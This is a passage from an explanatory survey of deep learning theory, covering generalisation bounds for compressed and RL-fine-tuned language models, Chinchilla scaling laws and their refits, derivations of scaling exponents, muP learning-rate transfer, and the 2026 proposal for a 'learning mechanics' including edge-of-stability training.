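The guarantee also applies only to the rounded and smoothed model. With C at 1/9, the smoothing moves a tenth of all probability to uniform guessing, and no developer would release a model like that. The contexts all come from the training data, so the theorem does not cover contexts from new documents. Nor does it cover text that the model writes itself, where each token becomes part of the context for the next. Finzi and colleagues consider it intuitive that good predictions in training contexts should carry over to new documents, but they list this as an open question.

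### Training with checkable rewards

A 2026 result is closer to what people want to know about a language model, which is how often it answers correctly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or coding tasks with tests, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) derives a lower limit on such a model's accuracy on new problems from the same source as its training problems.

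The proof is complicated by the fact that the model generates its answers at random. It can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, with odds that depend on the model. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound require randomness that doesn't depend on which model training picks. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model with a known technique, the Gumbel-max trick. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7. We can draw a random number between 0 and 1 beforehand and have the model answer "yes" if the number is below 0.7. Another model, with a probability of 0.4, can use the same number. For a whole vocabulary, the trick adds random noise from a fixed distribution to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This selects tokens with exactly the model's probabilities, but all the noise could have been drawn before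 training began. Once the noise is fixed, each model always gives the same answer to the same question.

The accuracy can now mislead in two ways, through a lucky draw of questions or a lucky draw of noise. Applying Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to each gives, for m questions, n answers per question and an update that takes L bits to describe:

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √( (L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

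The term 2 ln L accounts for encoding the description's length. Only the update has to be short, because the base model, Qwen3.5-4B with 4 billion weights, counts as part of the decoder and adds nothing to L.

To make the update short, Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" using a large update, without regard to its length. They then trained a "student" with just 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided a training signal for every token, which is more informative than a single reward at the end. They then rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The complete updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, so the longest fits into 1,000 bytes. The bound remains valid because it depends only on the final update, not on how it was found. When they skipped the teacher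 and trained the small update directly, the bound was 15 per cent worse on average.

The tests covered four areas: mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and translating questions into SQL database queries. In each, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. For mathematics, 7,726 bits and 456,285 questions give a margin of 8.6 points, and measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 questions adds another 2.2. Here too, compression reduced accuracy, leaving the students with only 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy.

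Part of the gain over the base model may come from learning the required answer format. A general-knowledge answer counted only if it was inside a particular kind of box, and an SQL query only if it was between prescribed tags. The proof also assumes that the base model was fixed before the questions were drawn. Qwen3.5 dates from February 2026, and some of the question sets, such as the exam collection MMLU, had been public for years. If the base model's original training included them, the prior depends on the data and the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

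### The case for simply testing

Zhu and colleagues also prove a theorem about questions from a different source than the training data, and it supports the main objection to their approach. If the evaluation questions played no part in producing the model, the formula no longer includes the description length. The same is true of unused questions from the original source. With 4,096 of them and 64 answers to each, the margin is 2.4 points instead of nearly 11. The same margin would apply to the teacher, so nobody would have to give up accuracy to keep the update short. Each training run left most of the 456,285 mathematics questions unused, since it consisted of 200 steps with 64 questions each and so used at most 12,800.

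Dziugaite and Roy's bounds of 16 to 22 per cent, against a test error of 3 per cent, support the same conclusion. When examples are few, holding some back for testing does hurt the model, because it cannot train on them. But compression bounds are also weakest then, because each bit of the description loosens the bound more when m is small. Testing on fresh data is the better way to find out how often a model fails.

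Defenders reply that the bounds are meant to explain, which a held-out test cannot do. Dziugaite and Roy argue that an explanation has to identify a property of trained networks and prove that it leads to low error. A vacuous bound does not provide that proof, but compression bounds do, at least for the compressed model. They can also indicate what training does. An update of 1,000 bytes is much too small to encode a working knowledge of SQL, so the large improvement on SQL tasks suggests that the base model already had most of the ability.

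This is a good defence of the research but an incomplete explanation. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument establishes that a model's information content is low but not why, a limitation Wilson's account shares. And when a bound allows a generalisation gap of 1.8 nats but the real gap is close to zero, simplicity as the theory measures it explains only part of the performance.

If a bound is meant to explain why a model generalises, its proof should at least depend on the property it cites. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, studied GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their bound depends on how many different features occur across the data, and becomes informative with about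 50,000 evaluation sequences. They freeze both networks before the evaluation and concede that Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the features, would give a tighter bound, but say it would provide no structural insight. If the guarantee is stronger without the features, it is hard to see how their bound could show that sparse features are the reason the model generalises.

### Bounds for the model people actually use

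Than and Phan object that compression bounds apply only to the compressed model, not the original. The theory does not limit how much the two models' behaviour can differ, so a tight bound for the compressed model need not be informative about the original. Their own bound applies to unmodified image networks, but it has the problem with memorised labels discussed earlier, and it ranks networks poorly. With a random division of the data space, the bound for each of their 30 networks is its training error plus 36.65 percentage points. The network with the lowest bound, 40.1 per cent, has a test error of 20.3 per cent, while the network with the lowest test error, 11.8 per cent, has a bound of 42.2 per cent.

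*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses the substitute's error to bound the original's. The original can be wrong only where the substitute is wrong or where the two give different answers, so its true error is at most the substitute's true error plus the rate of disagreement. A compression bound limits the substitute's true error. To bound the disagreement rate, one runs both models on fresh inputs and counts how often their answers differ. The inputs need no labels because the count doesn't depend on which answers are right.

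The method works for any model, but each mistake of the substitute that the original model corrects counts as a disagreement and raises the original's guaranteed error limit. On CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues used an original network with a test error of 5.8 per cent and a substitute with a test error of 15 per cent. The guaranteed limit was 35 per cent for the original and 20 per cent for the substitute. The tightest limit, 17 per cent, came from training the substitute on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, which is again a held-out test. The results were weaker for language models. For GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the guaranteed limit on the loss was 0.152 out of a possible 0.18, while the measured loss was 0.010.

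Prompts avoid the need for a substitute. A developer who leaves a language model unchanged and searches only for a good instruction is choosing among short texts. Another language model can supply the prior by assigning each text a probability. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports that Akinwande and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to get guaranteed limits within a few percentage points of the true test error on large image datasets. Madras and colleagues tried it with at most 160 labelled comments, asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech. They conditioned the prior on a sentence describing the task, which made natural instructions for that task more probable. The best prompt was "Is this hate speech?", with a test error of 11 per cent and a guaranteed limit of 47 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. A longer, more detailed prompt had a slightly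 lower training error but a limit of 95 per cent or worse, because the prior gave it a much smaller probability. Even the 47 per cent limit is barely better than the 50 per cent error expected from tossing a coin. Testing a fixed prompt on 160 fresh comments would give a limit only 8.5 points above the measured error.

Bazinet and colleagues' disagreement count looks more useful for comparing two versions of the same model. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and want assurance that this does little damage. For GPT-2 and the smaller language model DistilBERT, the count gave an upper bound of about 2 percentage points on the increase in error from rounding to 4 bits. This guarantee requires unlabelled reviews that were not used to train or round the model, but it does not depend on description length.

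## Scaling laws and learning-rate transfer: predicting large training runs from small ones

The guarantees discussed so far apply to models that already exist. Before an expensive training run, a developer wants to know how large to make the model, how much text to use, which learning rate to set and how good the result will be. Developers can usually afford only one attempt, so they have to get the answers from much smaller runs. To do this, they use scaling laws and a rule for carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fitted to measurements and that theorists have since tried to explain. The learning-rate rule came from the theory of infinitely wide networks, and experiments have since corrected the explanation of why it works.

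### Dividing a budget between weights and data

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its size: each time the number of weights grows by some fixed factor, the reducible part of the loss shrinks by a fixed factor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and fitted the formula

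L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit.

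Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total computation is C ≈ 6ND. If C is fixed, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Making N 1 per cent larger lowers the second term by about α per cent, but D is then 1 per cent smaller, which raises the third term by about β per cent. At the best split the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

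N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, so with 100 times as much compute, the model should have 10 times as many weights and train on 10 times as many tokens.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the constants and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These values make G about 0.12 and the exponent 0.513. For the 5.76 × 10²³ operations that DeepMind used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, the best model therefore has about 72 billion weights and 1.33 trillion training tokens, or 18 tokens per weight. Its predicted loss is 1.97 nats, of which 1.82 is the irreducible E. Halving the part of the loss above E takes 7.3 times the weights and 6.7 times the data, and therefore 49 times the computation.

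Hoffmann and colleagues had reached a similar recommendation in 2022 and tested it by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. They had based the recommendation on fits to models at most about a quarter of Chinchilla's size, but Chinchilla outperformed both Gopher and the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

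### How far to trust a fitted law

The scaling law that Chinchilla replaced was also fitted to measurements, but its recommendation was wrong. According to Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the computation called for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed this and built ever larger models, most of which they trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the error to the learning rate, which normally falls over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, set for 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs stopped while the rate was still too high. This made small datasets look less useful than they were. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) mentions another explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues left some of the weights out when counting model size.

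Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the Chinchilla fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of dots in a published graph. The original constants did not fit these points well. They also implied about 70 tokens per weight, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave about 20, which is also the ratio at which Chinchilla was trained. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them, and the published value of β had lost digits to rounding. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. With the refit, all three methods give about 20 tokens per weight. The refit's individual constants are still uncertain (the standard error of B is 1,293), but the exponent that governs the split between weights and tokens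 has a standard error of only 0.02.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* perturbed the analysis in various ways and found the guidance robust. However, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more data than the formula recommends.

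The Chinchilla formula is also less accurate far from the training runs it was fitted to. On one collection of runs in *Skaling* (2026), its error was about three times larger when it extrapolated far beyond the fitted runs than when it interpolated between them. The paper also tests an alternative formula that lets the effects of model size and data interact. The alternative was clearly more accurate than the Chinchilla formula close to the fitted runs but hardly more accurate far from them.

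A more serious limitation is that the formula predicts loss, while users care about what a model can do. With the refitted constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 nats, only about 0.03 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of the MMLU exam questions correctly, more than seven percentage points above Gopher, and the formula gives no way to predict that gap from the difference in loss. Loss and ability can even move in opposite directions. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of a 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 trained with different settings. The version with the lower loss (1.98 against 2.03) was better at guessing the last word of a passage without examples (73.5 against 70.8 per cent), but worse when first given several worked examples (74.7 against 77.1 per cent). The loss is an average over every token in the text, and most tokens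 have little to do with any particular task.

### Attempts to derive the exponents

A theory of scaling laws should predict α and β before anyone trains a model. Most attempts start from power laws in the data. Suppose a language model has to learn many separate skills, the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, and the model learns the most common skills first. Once it has learned n of them, its remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest, which falls roughly as 1/√n. A power law in the data thus produces a power law in the loss. But nobody has a list of the skills in real text, so the 1.5 is an assumption. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the power law of word frequencies, which linguists have measured, and connects it to neural scaling through a chain of theorems.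 However, the theorems do not give the exponents that experimenters observe.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do predict an exponent, the one for data. Their argument has three steps:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−κ). With P training tokens, random noise in the measured link is of order 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use only those links that exceed the noise, which means tokens up to a distance of about P^(1/(2κ)).
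2. Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, the excess loss is the uncertainty at the edge of that reach. Combining the first two steps gives P^(−γ/(2κ)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, they measured γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141. They then trained small transformers on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates, with no constants adjusted to fit.

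This is the most impressive derivation so far, but it covers a small part of the problem. It does not address model size, and the useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models handle over 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to estimate γ from the losses of trained language models, so the measurement is less independent of training than the formula suggests, although they got consistent values from several quite different types of model.

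Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data. In their account, the error is the sum of three parts. The first is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because the slopes that drive learning shrink as the model's predictions become more confident. The second is inversely proportional to the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. A model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and the average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m. The third is inversely proportional to depth, the number of layers, because the layers do similar work and their errors partly average out. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of weights N grows as the cube of the width, so the second and third parts both fall as N^(−1/3). If training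 time is used as the measure of data, α and β should then both be one third.

Besiroglu and colleagues' values of 0.348 and 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02, are compatible with the one-third law. Cagnetta and colleagues' values of 0.14 to 0.19 are far from the exponent in the Chinchilla data. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, with the data determining the exponent early in training, when predictions are still vague, and the one-third law applying later. They call their proposal a hypothesis that needs more verification, and they left the least-trained Chinchilla models out of their fits. As Simon and colleagues conclude, no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings. Engineers can instead measure the exponents for their own models and data.

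### Infinitely wide networks

Kaplan and colleagues' mistake shows how much a forecast depends on using a suitable learning rate for every run. Testing many learning rates on a large model takes too much compute, so it is only practical on a small one, but with standard settings the best rate changes with model size. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, widening a simple network from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer changed the best learning rate by about a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrow network gave very bad results in the wide one.

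Theorists approached the problem by asking what happens as the width goes to infinity, because large numbers of neurons are often easier to describe than small ones, much as the pressure of a gas is easier to predict than the path of one molecule. The network's behavior in the limit depends on how quickly the weights shrink as it widens, and the network still learns in two kinds of limit.

In the lazy regime, which follows from the usual starting weights, each weight moves by a vanishing amount. The output still changes, because so many tiny movements add up. Since the weights barely move, the slope of the output with respect to each weight stays practically constant, and the network behaves like a linear model. A single function then describes its training, the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, it multiplies the slope at x by the slope at x′ for every weight and adds up the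 products:

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (slope of the output at x) × (slope of the output at x′)

If a small training step corrects the network's answer on a photograph x, K(x, x′) determines how much its answer on another photograph x′ changes. Because K stays fixed during training, theorists can predict what such a network will learn and how large its test error will be. But its features, the quantities that its inner layers compute from the input, also stay as they were at the random start. Real networks improve by changing their features, and the lazy theory often greatly overestimates how much data they need.

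The rich regime results from making the final layer's weights smaller still, in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width. The earlier layers then have to change noticeably to affect the output, so the network learns features even at infinite width. The earlier experiment with output multipliers of 30 and 0.1 shows the same two regimes in a network of 200 neurons.

### How updates must scale with width

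Yang and colleagues show what goes wrong with standard settings using a small network with one input, n hidden neurons and one output. Neuron i has an incoming weight uᵢ and an outgoing weight vᵢ, and for an input of 1 the output is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. In the standard setup, the weights start as random numbers, with the uᵢ of size about 1 and the vᵢ of size about 1/√n, so the initial output is moderate in size.

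The slope of the output with respect to vᵢ is uᵢ, and vice versa. One step of gradient descent therefore changes vᵢ to vᵢ + θuᵢ and uᵢ to uᵢ + θvᵢ, where θ depends on the learning rate and on the error. Multiplying out gives the new output:

Σuᵢvᵢ + θΣuᵢ² + θΣvᵢ² + θ²Σuᵢvᵢ

The term θΣuᵢ² causes the problem. The sum contains n positive numbers of size about 1, so the term is about nθ. With 100 neurons the step changes the output by about 100θ, and with 10,000 neurons by about 10,000θ. A learning rate that suits the first network is therefore far too large for the second.

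Dividing the learning rate by n stops the explosion, but the features then barely change. In the network with 10,000 neurons, each uᵢ would move by only about a millionth of θ, so training would be in the lazy regime.

The solution is to start the vᵢ at size 1/n, divide their learning rate by n, and multiply the learning rate of the uᵢ by n. The second term becomes (θ/n)Σuᵢ², which is about θ. The third becomes θnΣvᵢ², which is also about θ because Σvᵢ² is now about 1/n. The output then changes by about 2θ at any width, and the features change too, because each uᵢ moves by an amount of order θ.

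The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, applies the same reasoning to every layer: each should change as much as it can without making the network's values grow uncontrollably as its width increases. The exact rule depends on the training method. Most developers of language models use Adam, which moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, however steep the slope is. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up contributions from n inputs. When training adjusts its weights to suit a particular input, all n small changes push its output in the same direction, so the output moves by about n times the learning rate. To keep that movement constant as n grows, the learning rate must be proportional to 1/n. For a network 16 times wider, the rules under Adam are as follows.

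| Weights | Starting size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | one quarter | one sixteenth |
| Output layer | one sixteenth | one sixteenth |

If 0.008 is the best learning rate for the hidden layers at a width of 256, a developer would use 0.0005 at a width of 4,096. Transformers also need a change to the scaling of the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

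### Tests on language models

Yang and colleagues tuned small models under these rules and copied the settings to large ones. In a translation task, they tuned a model with 4 million weights and applied the settings to one with 40 million. Training diverged when they copied the settings in the standard way. With μP, the larger model reached a median score of 35.33, slightly better than the 35.00 from tuning it directly with the same amount of computation. For the language model BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, settings from a model with 13 million gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for an established set of hyperparameters.

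The largest test was on the 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3, which is 4,096 wide. Its settings were tuned on a smaller model, 256 wide with about 40 million weights. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model once, and the result was comparable to the published GPT-3 with 13 billion weights. The learning rate may not account for the whole improvement over the retrained baseline, however. That baseline used a different attention mechanism by mistake, and the μP model needed higher numerical precision because its training kept diverging.

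They also found that settings that restrain overfitting, such as weight decay, do not transfer, because the right values depend on the size of the dataset as well as the size of the model. The proof covers only width, so the evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time was purely experimental.

### Why a narrow model is a good guide

The infinite-width theory implies that the best learning rate settles down as models get wider, but it does not establish how wide they must be. Yang and colleagues considered this a puzzle. For the small model to be useful, it must be wide enough that its best learning rate matches the large model's, but the large model must still be clearly better, or there would be no point in training it. The best learning rate must therefore settle at a much smaller width than the loss does.

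*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that in linear networks, which have no non-linear steps between layers, the best learning rate approaches a fixed non-zero value as width grows. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, point out that this isn't enough to make transfer worthwhile. Near the best rate, the loss curve is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so an error in the rate raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the error. Suppose that at width n the best rate is off by n^(−q) and the loss is n^(−p) above its limit. Copying the rate to a much wider model then adds about n^(−2q) to the loss, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that tuning a small model saves computation in the long run exactly when 2q is greater than p. If p and q are both 1, quadrupling n cuts the loss gap to a quarter and the loss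 added by transfer to a sixteenth. If p is 1 but q is one half, both shrink at the same rate, and tuning a small model has no advantage over tuning the final model directly.

Either case can occur under μP. In one artificial task, the best learning rate hardly changed up to a width of several thousand neurons, then jumped at 8,192. Learning rates seem to transfer more reliably in language models, and Ghosh and colleagues offer a reason. They split every update into the few directions that reduce the loss most and all the others. In transformers of different widths, the leading directions accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models. The leading directions may therefore largely determine the best learning rate, which would let researchers tune it on a narrow model and use it on a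 wide one. This is still a conjecture, and with the training method Muon the improvement was spread over many more directions.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) challenges the standard explanation more directly. The 1/n rule assumes that updates line up with the inputs. In the paper's experiments with LLaMA models of up to a billion weights, this held only briefly at the start of training. One reason is that each update combines contributions from about a million tokens, while the layers have at most 6,144 inputs, so the contributions interfere with one another. For most of training, the wide network's updates should therefore not have been smaller, relative to its weights, than the narrow network's.

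They conclude that weight decay makes up for this. At each step, it shrinks every weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Several groups had noticed that μP works well only if λ rises as η falls, so that a rate 16 times smaller comes with a decay 16 times stronger. This keeps the product ηλ the same, and the weights eventually settle at a size where the relative change per step depends only on that product. The wide network's relative updates start at a sixteenth of what they would have been without μP, and the difference gradually disappears.

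This amounts to a warm-up, a period of low learning rates at the start of training, which developers often use anyway. Kosson and colleagues largely reproduced the benefit by replacing μP's scaling with a warm-up that rises exponentially. The substitute needed some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates, and a longer ordinary linear warm-up did not work. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports that recent research found μP has its effect mainly early in training. The rule apparently works for a different reason from the one that led theorists to it.

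### Depth, and use by developers

Large models are deeper as well as wider, and the theory of depth is less settled. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) cites a 2023 proof by Jelassi and colleagues that, for simple networks, the highest workable learning rate falls as depth^(−3/2), so quadrupling the number of layers cuts it to an eighth. In a transformer, each layer adds a correction to a running total, and multiplying each correction by 1/depth or 1/√depth can keep the total finite. Simon and colleagues report that these two choices produce different trained networks and that it is not yet clear which matters more. *MuCon* (2026) builds on CompleteP, a 2025 method designed for transfer across both width and depth.

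Practice reflects this uncertainty. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) uses μP for models with more than 100 billion weights, in which only a few of many sub-networks are active at a time, but keeps the number of layers fixed because transfer across depth is unstable. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that a learning rate from a 12-layer image model transferred well to wider models but not to a much deeper one. This was a hard test because the small model had also trained on a different dataset. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) adds a separate cube-root rule for the length of training, and can then set the peak learning rate for any width and duration without further tuning.

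Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that used variants of μP, including ones from Cohere and the Falcon team. The evidence for the largest commercial models is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files suggest that xAI used μP for Grok-2, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites Yang and colleagues' work, which OpenAI employees co-wrote. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) says published tests on standard transformers go up to 10 billion weights, so outsiders have little direct evidence about how well the rule works at the largest sizes.

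### Whether the theory was necessary

One objection is that finding this rule didn't require infinite-width theory. The calculation for the small network takes a few lines of algebra. An engineer could also measure the best learning rate at several widths and extend the trend, as one does with a scaling law. Some of the theory's prescriptions also proved unnecessary. Kosson and colleagues cite Everett and colleagues (2024), who found that the output layer and attention didn't need special treatment, and that ordinary starting weights with a separate learning rate for each type of layer worked equally well or better.

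The history partly supports the theorists. Engineers had been guessing the settings of large models from small ones for years, with erratic results. *Tensor Programs V* was the fifth paper in a theoretical series and, by its own account, the first with a major practical benefit. Fitting a trend to a single learning rate would also have missed the best solution. In a standard wide transformer, the rate has to be low to stop the output scores from exploding, and at that rate the word embeddings, the weights that represent individual words, hardly learn. Yang and colleagues found that even at its best learning rate, such a model did worse than one using μP. To do better, an engineer has to know that different layers need different rates, and finding several rates by trial and error takes many more training runs. The small calculation is easy only for someone who already knows what to hold constant,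 and researchers learned that by studying which infinite-width limits allow features to change.

The idea was therefore more useful to engineers than the theorems were. The proofs cover a limit that no real network reaches, and they rest on assumptions that Kosson and colleagues found to fail early in training. It took experiments to show that the rule works at ordinary widths, needs a matching change in weight decay, and becomes unreliable when the depth changes.

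## The 2026 proposal for a mechanics of learning, and its critics

Scaling laws, infinitely wide networks and the sharpness plateau came from researchers working on separate problems. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors published in April 2026 and revised in November, argues that such results are growing into a single science, which they call learning mechanics. In *learning mechanics*, an accompanying podcast from Imbue, the two lead authors recall that the paper began at a week-long retreat in the Berkshires. The group, most of whom had recently finished their doctorates, tried to work out what their projects had in common.

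Simon and colleagues use "theory" to mean an account of the important properties of a network's training, internal representations, final weights and performance. It should start from the known ingredients (the network's design, the data, the loss and the update rule) and make numerical predictions that simple experiments could prove wrong. It need not track every weight. They use the word "mechanics" by analogy with physics, since gradients move a model through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through ordinary space.

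Classical learning theory has a different aim. Its guarantees hold for every source of data and are often too weak to be informative. A mechanics of learning would predict what typically happens. Its proponents expect it to fail in some small or artificial cases, and they accept this in order to be accurate about realistic networks. The possibility of failure matters more to someone who needs assurance about one particular system, because a prediction that is right for almost all networks is not guaranteed to be right for that one.

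They offer five lines of evidence:

1. Theorists can solve the training equations of some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity, as in the lazy and rich regimes.
3. Some aggregate quantities follow simple empirical laws, among them the scaling laws.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training, as μP does for width.
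5. Very different systems behave alike. Image generators with different designs, for example, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The fifth line of evidence is the most indirect, because shared behaviour suggests that a simple explanation exists but doesn't supply one. Several groups have reported that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models improve, but Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 result that the finding depends heavily on how similarity is measured. The proposal is most convincing where a calculation matches an experiment, and two cases show this best.

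### Why networks learn strong patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which have no non-linear steps between layers. Such a network can represent only linear functions, however many layers it has, but its training is still complicated because the weights of different layers multiply one another.

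In one of their simulations, a network learned 1,000 features for each of 32 items arranged in a family tree. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the correlations between items and features into independent components, each with a strength s. If the items were living things, the distinction between plants and animals would affect many features and have a large s, while the distinction between two similar birds would have a small s.

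In a network with one hidden layer, the signal for a single component passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so the network reproduces the component with strength ab. Training should bring ab to its target value s, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². With a small learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes a by ηb(s − ab) and b by ηa(s − ab), so if the two weights start equal, they stay equal.

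Let u = ab be the strength learned so far. One step changes u by a times the change in b plus b times the change in a, ignoring a much smaller product of the two changes. This adds up to η(a² + b²)(s − u). Because a and b are equal, a² + b² is 2u, and

change in u per step = 2ηu(s − u)

The same equation describes a population that grows in proportion to its size until it runs out of room. Learning is slow at first because each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. It then speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. Solving the equation gives the number of steps needed to get from a starting strength u₀ to u:

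steps = (1 / 2ηs) × ln( u(s − u₀) / u₀(s − u) )

Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, both components start at 0.001, and their full strengths are 4 and 1. The strong component reaches 90 per cent of its full strength after about 1,310 steps, when the weak one is still at 1.4 per cent. The weak one takes about 4,550 steps to reach 90 per cent. The loss therefore falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus.

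The order depends on the layers as well as the data. In a single-layer network, the weight w changes by η(s − w) at each step, so every component would reach 90 per cent after about 2,300 steps, whatever its strength.

The solution requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and starting weights arranged so that the components do not interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks starting from small random weights, which do not meet the second condition, still followed the predicted curves reasonably well. So did a network with non-linear neurons on the same task, although they warned that this result probably depends on the problem.

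Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Some researchers suspect that this helps networks generalise, because they would learn the signal before the noise. But only this qualitative pattern has carried over. The formula needs a list of strengths, and it is unclear what would replace them in a non-linear network trained on text.

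### Training at the edge of stability

The second case is the sharpness plateau. In the bowl model, the boundary of stability is a curvature of 2/η, or 200 for a learning rate η of 0.01. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by −0.9, so the weight overshoots but gets closer each time. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times as far from the bottom as when it started.

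Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a small network at this learning rate on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, as the bowl model predicts. For about 200 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked. After that it went on falling, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. The bowl model predicts that the loss would have kept growing.

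When the experimenters cut the learning rate by a third during training, the boundary moved from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately began to climb again until it reached the new boundary. A low enough learning rate can keep the sharpness below the boundary throughout training, but training is then slow. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps, against 1,000 at a higher rate.

*Self-Stabilization* (2022), by Damian, Nichani and Lee, explains why training does not blow up. A toy loss with two weights shows the mechanism, with x measuring the position across a valley and y the position along it:

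loss = ½yx² − 2y

The curvature across the valley is y. As y grows, the valley floor gets lower but the walls get steeper. The slope of the loss with respect to y is ½x² − 2. While x is close to zero, this slope is about −2, so training increases y, and the sharpness rises with it. Once y passes 200, x swings more and more widely. When x is more than 2 from the centre, the slope with respect to y becomes positive. Training then reduces y, the sharpness falls below 200, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again. The bowl model shows none of this because its curvature is constant.

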